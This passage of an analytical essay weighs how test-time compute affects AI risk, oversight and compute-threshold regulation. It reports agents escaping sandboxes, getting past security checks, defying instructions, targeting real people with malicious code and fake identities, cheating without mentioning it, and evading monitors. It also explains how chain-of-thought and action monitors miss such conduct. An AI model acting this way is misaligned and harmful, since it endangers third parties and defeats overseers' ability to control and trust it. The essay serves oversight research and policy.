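Cohen replies in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* with the example of an agent that is repeatedly dropped into unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward in each game and then pursue it. Cohen argues that an agent that has learned this strategy would find it effective elsewhere too, and that people differ because evolution also gave them innate drives. The example shows that a very adaptable agent must be able to investigate where its reward comes from, but it is weaker evidence that the agent would pursue reward everywhere, including when that meant seizing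 control of the reward from its developers.

Cohen has also designed an agent whose objective counts only the reward it receives during the current episode. The agent works with a person in a sealed room. When the person presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent might understand how its advice would affect the rest of the world, but those effects could not change its score, however much test-time compute it had. The drawback is that businesses often need agents that can interact with the outside world continuously.

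### A model trained to keep going

Current agents have taken unwanted actions while pursuing much shorter goals. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI (2026) described problems with an internal model it had designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem, two months earlier.

The new model's developers were running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met such a restriction. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for a way to act outside the sandbox.

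In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on its internal Slack. The contest's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

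On another task, the model tried to get private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it found a way around the check and openly explained what it was doing.

Neither case required a long goal horizon. In the toy example, the agent had to wait ten steps to make up for what it gave up, but removing an obstacle to the current task brings a benefit as soon as the agent can finish. An objective that ends with the task can therefore favour getting around a restriction, unless it gives enough weight to obeying the rules.

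A larger budget makes more difference when a model is persistent. Suppose each attempt to get past a restriction has an independent 2% chance of working. A model that gives up after one attempt succeeds 2% of the time, whatever its budget. A model that keeps trying succeeds 64% of the time if its budget allows 50 attempts, and 98% of the time if it allows 200. In the contest, a half-hour limit would probably have ended the run before the model got out. Earlier models gave up without needing a limit.

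OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests based on the failures. It also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs. It trained the new model to retain them better and reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI also gave users a clearer view of each session and added a monitor that follows whole runs and can pause them.

OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of its unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to shut down every program it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

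Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing a candid account, but argued that it had not fixed the main problem, because better monitoring catches attempts to get around restrictions without removing the model's motive for making them. He also doubted that the model had just forgotten to stay in its sandbox, and thought its goals were overriding its instructions. In his view, a developer that keeps patching individual failures is "sitting on a time bomb", and may sometimes have to abandon a training run and start again.

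OpenAI's staff defended the response. Roon, an employee who posts under that name, thought it was a good sign for safety that the company had withdrawn a popular system even though this slowed its work. Dean Ball called for careful measurement and monitoring rather than alarm or complacency.

The case of the private solutions supports Mowshowitz, because the model explained that it was getting around the check, so it had not forgotten it. But OpenAI's memory training did improve behaviour on long runs, which suggests that forgetting was part of the problem. OpenAI does not report how often the retrained model still attempted unwanted actions. Those figures would help separate the training's effect on the model from the improvement in monitoring.

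### AISI's incident in July 2026

A week after OpenAI's announcement, AISI discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had been targeting real people and organisations. The task was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

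| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

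AISI identified several causes. The agents were persistent, and the task was hard. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task, but agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the information they needed. Nobody had explicitly told the agents not to deceive real people or use the internet in this way, and AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran.

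The numbers are a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave in ordinary use. The conditions were unusual, and the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The difference between models still shows that a long, difficult task was not enough by itself to produce this behaviour, since all seven worked on the same pair of simulated networks.

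AISI could not at first tell whether the agents knew that their targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied this by recreating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers produced similar results.

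This weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research if it were a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons, which Thorstad took as evidence that language models are less likely to pursue a badly specified goal at all costs. Mythos 5 could also recognise the harm when asked, but often went ahead when it had a task to finish.

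An agent's belief that it is in a simulation is sometimes more reasonable. Anthropic reported four other incidents in which its models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly given them access. By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had enabled internet access deliberately.

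More recent models have not necessarily improved. In a September 2026 evaluation summarised in AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. In October, AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm even when the model behaves unexpectedly.

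### Separating run length from training

Neither incident isolates the effect of test-time compute. OpenAI had trained its model for long-running work, so it differed from its predecessors in persistence as well as running time. AISI compared differently trained models from several developers. A larger budget gave the persistent models more opportunities to act, but it doesn't explain why they acted in ways their operators had not approved.

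A cleaner experiment would give one model the same tasks, tools and instructions, and change only the limit on how long it could run. Recording when each run first goes wrong would help show whether the risk changes over the course of a run. Suppose 1% of runs go wrong in the first hour. If the rate stays at 1% an hour among runs that have not yet gone wrong, longer runs give the model more chances for the same behaviour. If the rate rises to 3% by the tenth hour, something about long runs is making behaviour worse. OpenAI's finding about forgotten instructions suggests that this can happen. If almost all the failures come in the first hour, extending the run adds little risk.

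Researchers would have to compare runs on the same task, because easy tasks finish early and leave mostly hard ones running. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, so the failure rate could otherwise rise in longer runs because the remaining tasks are harder. Varying the number of actions separately from the amount of reasoning before each one would also help. An agent that reasons more might recall its instructions or find a way around them, while an agent that takes more actions has more chances to carry out whatever it decides.

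*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent can take in a row without human involvement. Developers can check individual actions and rule out the harmful ones, but they can't be confident that every combination of thousands of actions is safe. In the simplest version, regulators would allow sequences of T actions if experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions have very low risk.

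The danger might rise suddenly even though the limit would increase gradually. An agent could spend 99 harmless-looking steps gaining someone's trust and do the damage on the hundredth. A limit on each run would also miss a plan that passes from one agent to the next. The reused accounts in AISI's test show that this is possible.

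## What overseers can see

A limit on how long an agent may run applies even when the agent is behaving well. If an overseer could see a run going wrong and stop it, the agent could otherwise keep working. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The overseer is usually another AI model, called a monitor, which reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. When the monitor flags something, the developer can block the action, ask the agent for a different one, or send the case to a person.

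In principle, letting a system reason for longer makes oversight easier than building a larger model does, because the extra work appears as text rather than in the network's activations, which are hard to interpret. How much this helps depends on whether the text contains the reasoning that matters.

### Why hard problems leave a written trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) bases its case for reading a model's chain of thought on how transformers work. Within one forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The model can return a result from its last layer to its first only by writing a token, which it then reads as input.

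Suppose each layer of a model can do one step of a calculation in which every step depends on the one before. A model with 100 layers can do 100 steps before it has to write something, so in a 1,000-step calculation it must write intermediate results into its text at least nine times. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000), so a complicated intermediate result takes several tokens.

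Korbak and colleagues conclude that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks. They add that people can understand this text by default, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words in their ordinary sense. This readability is observed in current models, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning will catch a dangerous plan only if the plan is hard enough that the model has to work it out in writing. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for many of the worst risks, such as a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's computers. But as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work, a single action that takes no planning could do serious harm. The written reasoning also has to include the harmful part, and a model might write out only the harmless part and do the rest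 in its activations.

### When the model would have managed without it

Models also write down reasoning they don't need. An agent that deletes an old log file might first write "this log is out of date, so I'll remove it", but could have made the same decision without writing anything. By contrast, an agent that has to move 300 databases in an order that depends on how they are connected probably couldn't do it without keeping notes.

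Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's propensity to think out loud and its necessity to do so. An overseer who finds no harmful plan in a chain of thought has good evidence that there wasn't one if the model would have needed the text to carry out such a plan, but much weaker evidence if it wouldn't have. The refusal decisions that Ri and colleagues studied seem mostly not to have needed the text, since the models had nearly settled the outcome before they wrote passages weighing both sides.

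Researchers can test whether a model needs a chain of thought for a task by stopping it from writing one and checking whether it still succeeds. They can also alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes.

Reasoning can expose misbehaviour even when the model doesn't need it for the task. Korbak and colleagues report that models exploiting a flaw in their reward have written "Let's hack", and that models following instructions planted by an attacker have said so. But in AISI's tests of whether models cheat, covered in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, models often did not mention the cheating in their chain of thought. In some runs, a model considered whether a step counted as cheating and then took it anyway. When asked afterwards, models that admitted to an action AISI counted as cheating often described it as allowed, possibly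 because they had misunderstood the rules.

### Longer reasoning is harder to control

A chain of thought would be a poor safeguard if models could shape it at will. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether 13 reasoning models could do this. The researchers created more than 13,000 tasks by pairing problems from existing tests of science, general knowledge, software engineering and tool use with instructions about the reasoning text, such as writing only in lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. They then measured the share of chains of thought that followed the instruction.

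Frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in their chain of thought that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly.

Across two families of open-weight models, larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when the same models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold in a 7-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning on mathematics. A developer choosing between a larger model and a smaller one that reasons for longer would therefore expect the smaller one to have less control.

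Arithmetic may explain part of the effect of length. If a model follows an instruction in 99.9% of its sentences, it makes no mistakes in 100 sentences 90% of the time, but in 1,000 sentences only 37% of the time. The same arithmetic could help a monitor, which may need only one revealing sentence. It helps less if the model has no reason to keep returning to the subject it is leaving out. OpenAI also acknowledges that following a formatting instruction is only a stand-in for hiding the model's own aim.

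When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model could control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, mostly in tests that instructed it to try. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggested that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Tomek Korbak, who had worked on both the 2025 argument and the study of control, was more concerned, writing in a post quoted by The Stack that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

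The change also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A hypothetical monitor that caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's would produce that result even if both models misbehaved equally often. Astra may well be better behaved, as OpenAI concludes from this and other tests. But *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that OpenAI bases key evidence of the model's alignment on monitoring, so a fall in monitorability weakens that evidence.

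### Solving more without writing

For *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), AISI researchers interviewed 25 experts and concluded that current oversight rests on foundations that will probably erode unless someone intervenes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of the properties they track were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

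The clearest measurement comes from a study of mathematics problems that models solve without writing any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. A monitor can therefore no longer count on seeing some working for a 20-minute problem, as it could with earlier models.

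*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* used 37 sets of tasks, most of which called for a single-token answer, to estimate Astra's 50% horizon without written reasoning, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The curve fitted to the short-answer tasks gave 2.5 hours, but Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, so there were too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. The researchers added ten imaginary sets, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. That lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. The figure for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, was 3 minutes.

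A commenter objected to the imaginary failures because Astra might well solve about half of any new tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours. On that view, the data support only a rough lower bound of 8 minutes. Astra's horizon also varied widely between tasks. It was about 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle, and over an hour on judging whether another agent's actions amounted to sabotage. At 80% success, the overall estimate was only a minute and a half, even with the imaginary tasks included.

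The same researchers found that test-time compute does not have to produce readable reasoning. When they added 500 tokens of meaningless filler to competition mathematics questions, Astra's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points from 77%. The filler made little difference on several other tasks and lowered the score on one. Filler gives a transformer more positions at which to calculate in parallel, but it doesn't increase the number of steps the model can do in sequence. A token count therefore doesn't show how much reasoning a monitor can read.

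Readers of the post disagreed about how dangerous this is. One argued that four minutes of silent planning is enough for a model to think about escaping and choose harmless-looking first steps, and that a model on a long task can plan like this repeatedly. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too short for real long-term planning or for getting past good monitors, provided that developers are competent and the measurements can be trusted. That commenter was more worried about the trend.

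AISI also instructed models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words, which fits OpenAI's finding about length. The test did not measure how often models leave content out without being told to.

In another experiment, AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This pre-release version had its safeguards switched off but still refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every case that required the most complicated actions.

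Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them about a monitor, but 凤凰网科技 reports that their reasoning stayed transparent when they tried to tamper with their own activity records. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes reviewing both actions and reasoning as typical practice, so the results for an action-only monitor probably overstate what would get past one that reviews both.

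### Better prediction reduces the need to write

Much of the change seems to come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure progress there with perplexity. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers publish their models' perplexity as a shared measure of progress. A model that always gives the correct token a 10% chance has a perplexity of 10, which means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

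OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that models with lower perplexity are better at reasoning without writing out their reasoning. Some architectural changes also improve this ability. The researchers expect the chains of thought of more intelligent models to be harder to monitor, although they call their measures imperfect proxies. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence of the same strong correlation, and wants every frontier developer to publish its own figures.

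A plausible reason for the link is that internet text often gives the answer to a problem without the working. To predict that answer well, a model has to do some of the working in a single pass, so training that lowers perplexity also rewards calculation that is not written out.

This supports the idea that extra reasoning is easier to oversee than extra pretraining, at least for a given level of ability. If a small model needs 20,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem that a better-trained one solves with none, the small model gives a monitor far more to read. In practice, developers usually increase both pretraining and reasoning with each new model, so overseers get longer chains of thought from models that need them less.

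Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, as can training on text written by other models. Reinforcement learning reduced control in OpenAI's earlier study, but that result came from one small model trained only on mathematics. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards.

Looped architectures, which add computation without adding text, could weaken the advantage much faster. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety nonprofit, wants companies to publish regular, externally verified reports on how far their architectures allow this kind of hidden reasoning.

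### Training the text itself

Developers can also damage a chain of thought by grading it. If training penalises a model for writing about a forbidden act, the model may stop mentioning the act but still do it. Korbak and colleagues warn that less direct pressure could have a similar effect. For instance, training the final answer to look good may make the reasoning look good too, because the same weights produce both.

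OpenAI avoids grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but discovered that it had accidentally done so for several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough training pressure on chains of thought would reduce monitorability.

A strict ban on training models' written reasoning would also have drawbacks. Grading each step might make models reason more safely, or let developers supervise work whose results are hard to check. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that such training might turn out to be the right choice even if it makes monitoring worse.

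Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a way to train the text that avoids this trade-off. They reward a chain of thought for being informative about what the model then does. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the chain C reduces uncertainty about the output Y:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model complies with half of a set of requests and refuses the other half. Before reading anything, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about each decision. If the chain of thought always lets the observer predict the decision with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits remain, so the chain has provided 0.53 bits of information. Training increases this amount. It uses no monitor and no labels for bad behaviour, so it doesn't teach the model what a particular monitor looks for.

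The researchers tested the method on three models whose chains of thought they had deliberately made less informative, and monitorability improved in all three. On unaltered models, *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports better prediction of unsafe behaviour across three benchmarks. The method rewards text that predicts the output, but such text doesn't necessarily explain the model's motive. Prediction may be enough for a monitor to stop a harmful action, but not for an investigator to learn why the model chose it.

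### Runs too long to read

A readable chain of thought is useful only if somebody reads it. One person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 3,000 working years to read the 130 billion tokens from the Navier–Stokes agents, assuming three-quarters of a word per token. Even a single run of 10 million tokens would take about 500 hours, so people have to rely on monitors and read only what the monitors flag.

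A monitor can read a long run once without excessive compute, but retaining what it read is harder. Suppose a 10-million-token run has 10,000 actions of 1,000 tokens each. A monitor that rereads the run so far before approving each action processes about 50 billion tokens, or 5,000 times as many as the agent wrote. It can avoid much of this rereading by storing its intermediate results, but only while the run still fits in its context window.

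The agent has the same problem, so it keeps replacing earlier text with summaries. With the 130,000-token limit from AISI's experiments, a 10-million-token run would need at least 76 summaries. If each has a 98% chance of keeping a particular instruction, the instruction has only about a 22% chance of surviving all 76. A monitor that sees only the agent's current text would have no record of a lost instruction. It needs the original log, or at least a permanent copy of the agent's instructions and permissions.

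Summaries could also help an overseer find an agent's plans. When the program replaces old text with a summary, it normally discards the activations that went with that text, so the agent can continue a plan only if the plan is preserved in the summary, in a saved file or in the state of its environment. But the summary might contain only "continue with step 4", and the reason for step 4 could be a million tokens earlier.

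Some harm is visible only when a monitor considers many actions together. An agent that handles complaints might have permission to refund up to £20. If it misreads a rule and issues 10,000 refunds of £20, each one looks normal, but the company loses £200,000. A monitor would have to keep a running total to notice the problem.

Weak signs of trouble can add up. Suppose about one run in a thousand is going wrong, and a certain odd action is twice as common in those runs as in normal ones. Seeing it once changes the odds from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, which wouldn't justify stopping the run. Ten independent signs of that strength multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and bring them to about even. A monitor that scores each action separately and keeps no running total would never raise an alarm.

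OpenAI now monitors entire runs of Astra in internal use, including the chains of thought, much as it did for its long-running model after the sandbox incidents. It has added a similar system for all external use of Astra with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". AISI also introduced real-time monitoring before resuming its riskiest cyber tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

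### What more compute for the monitor buys

Long runs also produce many more false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions raises ten false alarms in a run of 10,000 actions. A company with 1,000 such runs a day would get 10,000 false alarms daily. If each takes ten minutes to review, that is full-time work for more than 200 people. If one run in a hundred contains a harmful action, and the monitor catches 90% of those, only about nine of the day's roughly 10,000 alarms are real.

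The company could require stronger evidence before the monitor raises an alarm, but the monitor would then miss more harmful actions. Suppose the monitor gives every action a suspicion score. Scores for harmless actions form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and scores for harmful ones form the same curve centred 4.37 higher. The third column of this table shows what the monitor catches at three thresholds.

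| False-alarm rate per action | False alarms per run | Caught with one reading | Caught with four readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 74% | 96% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 54% | 90% |

For the last column, the monitor scores every action four times and averages the results. The calculation assumes that half of the variance in the scores is random and differs between readings. Averaging four readings cuts the total variance from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625, which separates the two curves more clearly. Using four times the compute then reduces false alarms by a factor of 100 without reducing detection.

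The other half of the variance comes from mistakes the monitor repeats on every reading, such as misunderstanding what a command does. Averaging can't remove those, so even with unlimited readings the monitor would catch only 97% at the strictest threshold. If all of its errors were repeated this way, extra readings would not help.

Overseers can usually save compute by concentrating it on suspicious actions. Suppose a quick monitor screens all 10,000 actions and sends the ten or so it flags to a slower monitor. The slow monitor can use 100 times as much compute on each action and add only about 10% to the total. If it dismisses 95% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the real ones, the company gets one false alarm every two runs and still catches about 86% of harmful actions. However, the slow monitor can't catch harmful actions that the quick one missed, because it checks only flagged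 actions.

Korbak and colleagues suggest using monitors that reason before they judge or that question the agent about its actions. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) proposes measuring how well monitors perform, so that developers can decide how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs.

Even a better monitor can't recover information it never receives. In the tests of Astra's unwritten reasoning, one task was to judge whether other agents had committed sabotage. With a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, Astra caught 99% of the sabotage when it could read the agent's reasoning and 54% when it saw only the actions. The older GPT-5.5 scored 99% and 56%, so using a much stronger model as the monitor made no real difference, whereas access to the agent's reasoning greatly improved detection. Neither model wrote any reasoning before answering, so a monitor that thinks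 for longer might detect more sabotage from the actions alone.

Overseers may also be able to learn from the agent's activations. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, gave models hints, such as a leaked answer or a user's opinion, and tested whether monitors could tell when a model had relied on one. Some models reasoned in text and others in their activations. The monitors' success depended more on the task and on their access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written down. The tests covered mathematics and question answering, so they don't show whether the same access would be enough to follow an agent through thousands of actions.

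## Rules based on training compute

Laws on the most capable AI models mostly define which models they cover by the amount of computation used to train them. Running a trained model for a thousand times as long on a task does not increase that amount, so by default these laws do not account for test-time scaling.

### What the thresholds count

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of such a model must notify the Commission during development and take steps to make the model safe and secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can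 now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities before release as training compute, including some inference. For example, the total includes computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples the developer discards. It excludes computation used for safety evaluations or to generate publicly accessible synthetic data.

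Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. The developer then has the model write 5 trillion tokens of practice solutions, keeps them private, and trains the model on the best tenth. The extra training adds only 0.3 × 10²⁴ operations, but writing all the solutions adds 1 × 10²⁴, which brings the total above the threshold. Another 5 trillion tokens written for customers after release would not count toward the total.

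California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model. The law places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to BillTrack50. They must publish a safety framework, update it every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state (ZwillGen, 2025). Legislators acknowledged in the law's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state might then need another law. A large test-time compute budget is one way such a model could become dangerous.

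The EU has more ways to address this. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, notes that the code of practice for the AI Act requires developers to take inference compute into account. The EU's AI Office can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if its training compute fell below the threshold. SB 53 grants no equivalent power. But the code's requirement helps only with models the rules already cover, and officials would need to know what a smaller model can do with a large inference budget before they could designate it.

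The threshold is also becoming outdated. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and EU governments. Raising the threshold would exempt fairly ordinary models, but also more models that a large test-time budget could make dangerous.

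In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi cites DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold. The example shows that training compute is a poor guide to ability. It doesn't measure how much inference contributed, because R1's performance came from reinforcement learning as well as long chains of thought.

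### How much training inference can replace

Ord's earlier essay for Forethought offers a rule of thumb for that contribution:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations that gets 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or nearly 10²⁷. A model below the EU threshold could therefore perform like one above California's without any change to its weights. The rule has no upper limit, but Ord warns that many methods stop improving long before such budgets.

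He based the rule partly on work by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, who estimated in 2023 that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 10 to 100 times as much inference compute to perform equally well. In August 2026, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla checked that estimate against public benchmark results in a fellowship project at MIRI. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens the best model in each group needed to reach the same score.

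On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one group reached 70% with 111,300 tokens, while a group with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

| Estimate | Extra inference that replaces a tenfold increase in training |
|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 10 to 100 times |
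| Ord's rule of thumb for Forethought | about 27 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | about 25 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | about 14 times |
| Jones, for the board game Hex | about 15 times |

The corrected figure still falls within the range from Villalobos and Atkinson, but it implies that substituting inference for training takes less extra computation than the stated figure suggests. The true amount may be lower still, because the comparison counts tokens and a smaller model uses less computation per token. If the better-trained models had three times as many parameters, generating 14.4 times as many tokens with the smaller models would take only 4.8 times as much computation.

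Ruiloba Portilla nevertheless concludes that training compute thresholds remain useful. Extra tokens brought diminishing returns in every period studied, and models with more training scored higher at any given token budget. If that pattern holds, a developer needs large amounts of both training compute and tokens to reach the highest performance, so a training compute threshold will still cover the most capable systems.

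Inference compute was also a worse substitute for training compute on some tasks than on others. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the same proportional increase in tokens raised the larger model's score by about five times as much as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. The larger model tended to have the advantage on harder benchmarks, which suggests that extra inference compute can't always bring a small model up to a large one's level on the tasks that matter most.

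However, this evidence has a large gap. Ruiloba Portilla looked at single benchmark runs, mostly on scientific and checkable questions, and left out repeated sampling with a filter to pick the best result. Such sampling works particularly well when an attacker can see whether an attempt succeeded, and AISI's hacking agents were still improving at 50 million tokens. A training threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, but it gives much less assurance about the models below it.

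### When the extra compute goes to users

Ord's analysis depends on whether developers use the extra inference to serve customers or to train the next model inside their own laboratories.

If the extra test-time compute goes to serving customers, each new model has a smaller immediate effect on the world. Ord quotes an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a leading model could then run millions of copies of it. If good performance takes 100 times as much computation per task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than human wages, which would give researchers and governments a chance to study them before they spread. That chance may be brief, because if costs fall by a factor of 4 each year, as Ord estimated elsewhere, a hundredfold extra cost disappears in a little over three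 years.

Stolen weights also become less valuable to some thieves, who avoid the cost of training but still have to pay to run the model. At $100 a task, running a stolen model on a million tasks would cost a company $100 million, while ten good answers about a biological weapon would cost a terrorist only $1,000. Ord therefore expects inference scaling to make theft less useful to anyone who wants to use a model widely, but to increase the number of models good enough for someone with a few dangerous questions.

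The same reasoning applies to models whose weights anyone can download. Users have less reason to want such a model if they must pay for enormous amounts of inference to get good results, so it matters less to the industry as a whole. But a determined user can still spend a large budget on one task, and no provider can cut them off.

Inference is also harder for governments to detect. Training works best when the chips are in one data centre, but developers can spread inference over many sites. Ord expects this to weaken chip export controls, checks on cloud customers and the monitoring of large data centres.

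### When reasoning becomes training data

When a lab uses extra inference in training, it can reduce the compute that a powerful model needs to run. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict the results of its own searches, so it could use much of what they discovered with very little compute. Each round of training used 25,000 games of Go, and Ord calculates that there were about 1,160 rounds. The final program had a rating of 5,185, when the best human players were in the low 3,000s. With the search switched off, the network still reached 3,055, the level of a professional.

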